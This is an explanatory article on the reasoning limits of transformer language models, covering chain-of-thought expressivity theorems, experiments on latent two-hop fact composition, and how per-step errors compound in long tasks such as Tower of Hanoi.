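How much a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input. The table combines the theorems that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey with a result from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). All four rows assume numbers with about log n bits. Some results for longer chains also assume an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens.

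| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading, including the swap problem, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

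Pairing up instructions solves the swap problem in log n rounds, but each round produces many results side by side, and a chain of log n tokens is too short to hold them. Chains this short don't help with other problems either, as the second row shows, because with a vocabulary of fixed size the number of possible chains is only a power of n. A circuit can try them all in parallel and pick the one that the model would have written.

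The proofs for the last row make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The hidden states are too small to hold the tape, so the model writes down each move and each symbol. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the model adds up the past moves to work out where the machine is, finds the last time it was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

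The content of the chain matters as well as its length. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a finished chain is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens, the model can do no better than a constant-depth circuit. Filler tokens can still help on some problems by adding parallel computation, but they don't carry a result from one pass to the next.

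He and colleagues also trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, to track reorderings through lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that wrote the running result after every instruction solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased this chain of results. Models trained to write shorter chains were less accurate and did not solve the task. Without any chain, models handled short lists but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers could handle longer lists.

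That last result fits the pairing method, in which each extra round doubles the length of the list a model can handle. If a round takes one or two layers, 20 to 40 layers are enough for a million instructions. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, 2024) proved that depth also helps with composition. A model with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence unless its hidden states grow as a power of n, but a much smaller model with one more layer can. This proof, too, relies on no unproven conjecture.

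### What the theorems leave open

These limits don't explain why a model loses track of a short list. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their result applies only when n is large enough, and doesn't stop a transformer from solving hard problems on small inputs. By the estimate above, many current models have enough layers to follow five objects through any list that fits in their context, so if one of them fails after twenty swaps, there must be another cause. The limits don't explain errors in running sums either, because adding up a list of numbers is in TC0 and so isn't ruled out at any length.

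The theorems also concern solving a problem exactly on every input. A shallow circuit that fails on some inputs may still be right on nearly all others, and a model like that would look competent in most tests.

Training may not find a solution even when one exists. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 19 tasks and compared the results with the predictions of seven theories. Predicting difficulty by treating tasks in TC0 as easy would have been right for only 10 of the 19. Parity was one of the tasks for which this prediction failed. Even on lists of just eight bits, models trained on 65,536 examples got only 50% to 59% right when tested on a sample of those same examples. Altabaa and colleagues suspect the cause is that flipping any single bit changes the answer. Earlier theoretical work found that this sensitivity makes good settings of the weights isolated and hard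 for training to reach. The models also managed to follow a chain of two lookups only at the smallest size, although a solution exists for every size.

Large pretrained models fit the theory even less well. Altabaa and colleagues tested five of them with reasoning switched off, and the TC0 prediction was right for 4 of 17 tasks. As lists got longer, these models failed to identify which of two symbols was more common, a task the small transformers had learned easily. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 (2025) solved most of the task settings up to the largest size tested. The chain-of-thought theorems allow for this improvement, but they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that any training method will produce them.

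## Combining facts without writing out the steps

A model that can name the performer of "Imagine" and John Lennon's spouse may still fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The theorems about depth don't explain this failure. Researchers call each fact in such a chain a hop, and two-hop questions are a common test of latent reasoning.

### From the song to the spouse

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters process questions like this one. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they discarded the questions it could answer with part of the wording missing, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

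The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find out what a hidden state represented. The method uses a different prompt, which lists a few names with descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with an x. The researchers replaced the hidden state of the x with the one they were studying and let the model continue. If it went on to write about John Lennon, they concluded that the state represented Lennon.

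When the models answered correctly, they usually went through three stages:

1. In the early layers, the hidden state at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon, the bridge entity.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the last token, "is".
3. In the middle to upper layers, the hidden state at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono.

In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 8 on average, and the answer at about layer 17. But Patchscopes often misses information. Even when the models answered correctly, it found the bridge entity at the first location only 46% to 75% of the time, depending on the model.

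These stages suggest that a model may fail when it completes the first step too late. Layers differ in which facts they can retrieve, so if the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that could retrieve his marriage, it can't go back to them. Biran and colleagues tested this idea on questions where a model could recall each fact separately but answered the combined question incorrectly. They recorded a hidden state from a later layer, ran the question again, and inserted the state at the same token in an earlier layer, so that the layers in between could process it again. This back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which token they patched.

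So the models often had what they needed to answer. But this is weaker evidence that bad timing caused the failures, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Direct measurements of timing are also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at about layer 12 on average in failed questions and at layer 9 in correct ones, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

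### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to longer chains and found that the final answer sometimes became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which they call layer-order inversion. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the question's subject at layer 5.6. Among questions where both were readable, the final answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop cases. A model that had to work out each entity from the previous one could not produce this order.

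The finding has limits. On two-hop questions, the average order is still the one Biran and colleagues described. In GPT-J-6B, the study's other model, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average for chains of every length.

To explain the inversions, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model recalls facts along several routes at once. One route goes from fact to fact. Another, which they compare to intuition, goes directly from the words of the question to likely answers, much as people reading "the capital of the country" may think of capital cities before they know which country is meant. When they damaged hidden states in the early layers, the damage harmed GPT-J more at the end of the question than at its subject, but harmed Llama 3 8B much more at the subject. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to rely more on the direct route.

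Back-patching, which inserts a late hidden state into an early layer, also fits this account. It could work by making the right answer easier to recall directly, instead of by giving the second lookup more layers to run in. The results don't settle which explanation is right.

It is also unclear whether the model has worked out an answer that can be read from its early layers. In those layers, Patchscopes often produces noise, and a common country or city can match the answer by accident. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs least related to the question, the average inversion on four-hop questions remained in Llama 3 8B, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. Some early answers may also be lucky guesses from the question's wording, which a test of reasoning has to rule out.

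### Tests that exclude shortcuts

Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shortcut. A model can link a question's subject directly to its answer, as in the Scarlett Johansson example. It can also guess from the wording, answering "United States" because that phrase often follows "the country of", whoever the question is about.

To exclude the first shortcut, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. To exclude the second, they asked each question again without the identifying details, replacing a name with "the person", for example, and dropped those the model still got right. They also dropped cases where the model wrote down the intermediate answer. A model's score is the share of the remaining questions it gets right, counting only those where it also gets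 each fact right when asked separately.

Without the filters, scores on a similar mix of questions were about three times as high. Yang and colleagues also checked an older, widely used set of questions about celebrities. For 85% of the questions, they found the subject and answer together in at least one document.

With the filters in place, GPT-4o combined the facts in 7.6% of cases, compared with 92.8% when it could write out its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another leading model of 2024, managed 8.4% without written steps. But these averages hide a striking difference:

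| Bridge entity | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| A year | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the test's 7,232 questions, so the overall score almost entirely reflects how models do with years. The country figures are based on at most 166 questions, but the gap between countries and years is too large for a single percentage to describe how well a model combines facts. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about countries together.

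The filters can't rule out that a subject and answer appeared together in a model's training data, because most companies keep that data private. But OLMo 7B's developers published all of its training text in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 suitable questions for which OLMo could recall both facts at some point in its training. It combined them correctly in 13 cases, and in 12 of these it had learned the separate facts first. The subject and answer never appeared together in its training text, so even a small model can sometimes combine facts it learned separately.

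Newer models do much better. The January 2026 test with the question about Tesla's age at death links unrelated facts through numbers. For example, one question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, and Roger Martin du Gard won in 1937. Few documents would mention both rubidium and the novelist, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

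| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved their scores with the help of filler numbers. Without them, Opus 4 falls to 17% on two hops and 5% on three, and Gemini 3 Pro falls to 18% on three. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

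Missing knowledge explains very little of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly without written steps, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Following a chain of lookups through text in the prompt is much easier for the model than retrieving one fact from its weights and using it to retrieve the next.

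### Two facts that a model has just learned

Testing models on invented facts avoids the problem of private training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay, and separately that Hay was born in a city named Showing. The researchers then asked them where Russ's spouse was born.

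The training data covered 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the pairs, it also included the combined question, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs. The models could recall the single facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four did no better than chance. An earlier version of the paper called this failure the "two-hop curse".

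Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the model failed because the facts were stored in the wrong order across its layers. If fine-tuning placed facts in layers at random, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so bad order alone should leave accuracy near 50%, not at chance. They also forced the right order on Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, but the model still failed. Something other than layer order must therefore cause the failure for facts learned this way.

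Llama 3 8B could, however, combine two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Its success with a shared training document is partly due to a shortcut, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach the model a direct link between them.

The model also had some success when only one of the facts was new. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model already knew from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such sets of facts, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the second facts, so its score was nearly a third of what it could have achieved. No document could have linked the fictional people to the answers, so this is good evidence of latent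 reasoning.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay", but to find where Hay was born, it has to use Hay as an input. A hidden state that is good for producing the word may be useless for looking up facts about the person. Writing out the steps removes this difficulty, because the model produces the word and then reads it. The hypothesis doesn't explain why combining two facts is easier when only one of them is new, a question Balesni and colleagues left open.

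### Repairing the bridge

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) tested a version of this idea by changing the bridge. Shi taught models a false new fact, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The second fact, here Japan's head of state, was always one that the model could have learned in its original training.

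The models could handle each hop on its own. After fine-tuning, they recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and they already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts before fine-tuning. They could also combine facts to some extent, getting 51% to 54% right without written steps on the same chains with the original, true facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, they got 30% right. They often answered with the bridge entity, for example giving "Latvia" as the official language of a Latvian citizen's country. Other times they answered as if the old fact were still true.

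Shi first looked for the layers where the second lookup uses the bridge entity. Shi took the original model's hidden state for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this helped most in layers 2 to 10, where it raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%. Naming the country outright gave 34%. Insertion in the late layers did little, which supports part of Biran and colleagues' account, that a bridge entity doesn't help if it arrives too late. But the model keeps using the bridge entity well past layer 10. Shi could cut off attention to it with almost no loss of correct answers only from layer 24 onward.

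Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the hidden state in these layers. At layer 24, the state at the end of the phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. The model had learned to answer "Japan" when asked about the person's citizenship, but its hidden state was still usually closer to the old country at the point where the second lookup needed one.

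To test whether this caused the failures, Shi replaced only the hidden state at the bridge with the original model's state for the new country. On 213 sentence-completion questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on how the model had learned the fact, to 54% or 55%. The same model scored 51% on the original facts in this format, so the replacement restored its usual ability to combine facts. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%, so the improvement did not come simply from disturbing the hidden state.

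The patch leaves the weights alone, so the second lookup must have been intact all along. The fault lay in how fine-tuning had stored the first fact. If so, a different way of training should prevent the failure. Shi added two terms to the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = L_usual + 3 × (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the trained model's hidden state at the end of the phrase about the person's country. The target, e, is the original model's hidden state at the same layer when it reads "Japan". The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squares of the numbers in the vector between them, so L_read is zero when the two states are identical. L_keep is a similar penalty for changing the hidden states for phrases about other people's countries. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

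The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions, counting an answer as correct if the model got either the sentence or a direct question right. CaKE is a rival method that adds practice questions written by another language model.

| Model | Original facts | New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | New facts, CaKE | New facts, changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
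| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 42% | 78% |

With the changed loss, all four models combined a new fact with an old one more often than they combined two facts they already knew. On sentence completion alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63% with a new fact and 51% with two known facts. Under a stricter score, which rejects answers that also name the bridge entity or the old answer, it scored 50% and 35%. The practice questions in CaKE helped little or not at all, which is hard to explain if the models only needed more practice at reasoning.

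When Shi changed only the target, pulling the hidden state towards the direction that makes the model produce the word "Japan", accuracy fell to 22% or 23%, below ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the suggestion from Balesni and colleagues that an entity needs different forms as an output and as an input. It also helps explain why their attempt to strengthen the bridge entity with extra loss terms failed, since one of their targets was the output word and the other was the word's initial list of numbers.

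On the paper's benchmark of fictional people and real entities, the changed loss raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. This was still about a quarter short of the 67% the model scored when the question named the real entity. The changed loss also causes some forgetting, though less than ordinary fine-tuning does. After training on a new fact, Qwen2.5-7B retained only 66% of the similar facts about other subjects that it could recall before, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

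Some failures with ordinary knowledge may have the same cause. Shi used the changed loss to retrain Qwen2.5-7B on facts it could already state, then asked questions that combined them with other known facts. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. So a model can store a fact in a form that lets it state the fact but makes it hard to combine with others.

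### When the second fact is the problem

These results all concern a new first fact and a familiar second one, so they don't show whether the same repair would work when both facts are new. Another study suggests that the second fact then causes a separate problem. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up symbols, so they knew all of its training data. The model learned all the individual facts, but the two-hop questions it practised used only some of them.

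The model eventually answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions during training. Later in training, it also improved clearly on questions where only the second fact had appeared this way. When the second fact had not, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted, even though the model could recall that fact correctly on its own.

Zhang and colleagues traced the successes to how the model represented the bridge entity. Early in training, its hidden state for an entity depended on which fact had led there. To measure this, they replaced the layer 5 state produced by one fact with the state produced by another fact for the same entity. At first the swap usually made the answer wrong. As training went on, the states became interchangeable, and accuracy on new questions rose at the same time.

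The failures came from the upper layers. For single-fact questions, the lower layers had already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. A simple linear formula could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. If the model has seen that fact only by itself, its upper layers have never learned to look it up. Accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially when the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on such facts, presented as hidden states instead of symbols. A looped design, which runs the same layers twice so that the second lookup can use the same weights as the first, also improved accuracy substantially.

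Zhang and colleagues agree with Shi that the bridge entity must take a form that later layers can use, but they disagree about which fact causes the failure. Both may be right about their own cases. Shi's models had learned the second fact in their original training, probably from many kinds of text, and could look it up once they had a usable bridge. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, the models had learned the second fact of each test pair only on its own, like the unpractised facts in the small transformer. That difference could explain why one new fact is easier than two, though nobody has yet tested this on those models.

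### Carrying the bridge to the answer

A usable bridge entity still has to reach the last token, where the model produces its answer. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) studied this stage in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B by asking the same two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The study kept only questions where the model knew both facts in that language and could not answer when part of the question was missing. Llama answered only about 35% of the remaining English questions correctly.

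To find the attention heads that carry the bridge entity, they estimated how much each head mattered for three kinds of question, and combined the results into a score:

score = importance for the first fact + importance for the two-hop question − importance for the second fact with the bridge entity named

The researchers first put the three measures on a common scale. A head scores high if it matters more when the model has to work out the bridge entity itself than when the question supplies it. They then replaced each candidate head's output with its average and kept the heads for which this made the right answer less likely. In Llama, 70 of the 5,120 heads passed this test for all five languages, as did 42 heads in Qwen. Other small groups of heads mattered mainly for one language each, and these groups hardly overlapped.

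Silencing all the shared heads together cut Llama's typical probability for the right answer in Korean to about an eighth of its original value. The effect was smallest for Qwen in Spanish, where the probability fell to a little under half. Silencing random sets of heads from the same layers lowered the probability by about 5% at most.

Kim and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, doubling the output of the shared heads on questions that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. This corrected 37% to 52% of the failures in Llama, depending on the language, and 12% to 35% in Qwen. Doubling random heads corrected an average of about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. These failures are examples of an unused ability, which a model shows under one condition but fails to apply under another. The model could recall each fact in the second language and could combine them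 in English, and strengthening the output of its existing heads was often enough to produce the correct answer.

The size of the shared heads' output differed by at most about 1% between successes and failures, so the measurements don't support the explanation that the signal was too weak. The heads may have sent the wrong information, or sent it in a form that later layers couldn't use. Kim and colleagues have not yet compared the content of the signals, so it is still unknown why the unaided model fails on these questions.

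## Why accuracy falls as a task gets longer

Writing out the steps helps models combine facts. But a longer chain of steps gives a model more chances to make an error, and in many tasks a single error makes the final answer wrong.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. The chance of getting through t steps is then

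P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^t

To find the length at which the model succeeds with probability s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At p = 0.999, that length rises to about 693 steps. When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that short tests can hide progress. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles the length of task that a model can complete, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

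The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that the model never corrects a mistake, but neither assumption is exactly true. A model that corrects half its errors has half the effective error rate, so its 69 steps become about 138. Errors can also cluster, as they did on Humanity's First Exam, and step accuracy can change during a task, which Sinha and colleagues set out to measure.

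### Testing execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, which means deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which means carrying them out. Their test measures only execution because it gives the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. The plan comes from the user, who names a word in each turn, and the model replies with the total of all the values so far. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

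The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. That implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, since 0.955^15 is about 0.5.

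The first turn is easier than the others, since the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a value. Models were almost perfect at lookup and at addition when they didn't have to keep a total, so neither task explains the errors by itself. Accuracy declined slowly when the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to add each one to its total. It declined much faster when the model also had to look each number up. This resembles the difficulty with two-hop questions, where the model also has to find a value and use it without writing it down first.

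Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task requires no extra knowledge. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models contain redundant circuits whose errors average out. They tried to imitate this averaging by sampling several answers from Gemma3 12B and taking a majority vote, but this helped very little.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier errors don't automatically lower this accuracy. One possible cause is the length of the text. Another is that models make more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

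To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history had the same length and format each time. This gives two differences:

effect of length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 with a correct history

effect of self-conditioning = accuracy at turn 100 with a correct history − accuracy at turn 100 with errors in the history

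Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

Larger models lost almost no accuracy from length alone. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this results from training. A language model learns to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. The same tendency lets a model learn from correct examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, including patterns of errors, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

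However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns. That score counts only runs without any mistake, and until the first mistake the history contains no mistakes to imitate. Self-conditioning matters when a model keeps working after an error, as AI agents usually do. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs from three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. Such labels from transcripts are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

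Thinking, in which a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before each answer, removed the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

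Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps but kept all earlier steps in the conversation still got worse as errors accumulated, so writing out steps is not enough to prevent the decline. Gemma3 12B, which had no reinforcement learning for reasoning, lasted longer when it was shown only its most recent turns. Some of this gain may come from the shorter text rather than the removal of earlier errors. Trimming the history also works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs, which is not true of most long tasks.

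Thinking also lets a model do more in one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words models could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the compounding formula, these lengths correspond to about one error in 1,900 steps and one in 9,800. Both models date from 2025 and have since had several successors, so the figures are better evidence of the value of written steps than of the current limit.

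### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The distinction between planning and execution helps with a dispute that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** The player moves a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
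- **Checker Jumping:** Rows of n red and n blue checkers swap places by sliding and jumping, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and both kinds fell to nearly zero accuracy on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of the reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, began to collapse at 7 or 8 discs. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they had most of their token budget left. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental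 limit.

Compounding errors would also produce a sudden collapse in this puzzle, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. The table applies the formula to an imaginary model that gets 99.5% of moves right.

| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
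| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

This imaginary model goes from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding over a range of four discs, though its accuracy on each move stays the same. Solutions to other puzzles grow more slowly. In Blocks World, according to *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), solution length grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. In Checker Jumping with ten checkers of each colour, which takes 120 moves, the model would still succeed 55% of the time.

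Compounding can't be the whole explanation, though. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in every large puzzle, but in Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with 10 discs and failed before move 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move must have depended on the size of the puzzle. Other failures came too early for length to explain them well. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes only 24 moves. Even a 5% success rate at that length would mean getting about one move in eight wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule of River Crossing after about four moves, although the puzzle takes 11.

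Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. In both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point as without it. They found this surprising, because discovering a method should be harder than following one. Sinha and colleagues point out that in Tower of Hanoi the models already follow the right plan for many moves, so supplying it adds little. On this reading, the models fail at executing the plan. The Checker Jumping result suggests that execution can also fail in a short task, perhaps because the method is less familiar.

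*BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, in non-thinking mode, to solve a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23 the model broke the rules by putting disc 5 on a peg that held the smaller disc 3. It then listed 40 more moves and stated at move 63 that every disc had reached the last peg, although the puzzle takes 127 moves.

### Objections and replies

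The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), attributes the results to the design of the experiments. Lawsen credits most of the paper to the AI model Claude Opus.

One objection is that models run out of room to write their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 discs but not 13. Lawsen first put the limit at 6 or 7 discs, which would have matched the collapse almost exactly, but this assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. After readers pointed out that models write the list only once, Lawsen corrected the figure and argued instead that models end their answers before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model did write that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues replied that most failures are wrong moves, not missing ones. With 8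 discs, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. The collapse also remained when they removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs.

Critics also objected, correctly, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original experiments included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised version but maintained that their conclusion still held, because most models already failed with three pairs.

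Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, instead of a list of 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and others nearly always succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data and that writing one doesn't test step-by-step reasoning. The programs show that the models can produce a correct plan, even if it came from their training data, but not that they can carry it out for hundreds of moves.

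Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out chance by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which always picks the most likely token. Its accuracy collapsed at 8 discs, slightly earlier than with random sampling, which still gave 18% correct at that size. Random sampling therefore didn't cause the collapse. Compounding errors could still explain it, because a model's most likely next move can also be wrong, and an error rate of one move in a hundred compounds just as quickly without randomness.

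### What later experiments found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position reached so far, which kept each answer short. The model still failed at around 8 discs, so a limit on answer length can't fully explain the collapse.

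The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four. It also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat that holds two, although three pairs had defeated most of the models in the original study. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of crossings work. Difficulty in this puzzle depends on how hard it is to find a valid plan and has little to do with the number of moves.

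Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence about Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request started with an empty history and contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which a program then passed to the next request.

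When the researchers tested single moves in this way, the error rate barely changed as they added discs, so models can make correct moves in puzzles far larger than 8 discs if they get the right information. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split the puzzle into short requests, but they asked for several moves each time and didn't supply the strategy, which may be why their version still failed.

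Even an error rate of one in a thousand makes a million correct moves in a row practically impossible, so Meyerson and colleagues added voting. For each move, they sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle is 99.9%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both. But one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such cases, the program discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, since these often contained confused reasoning.

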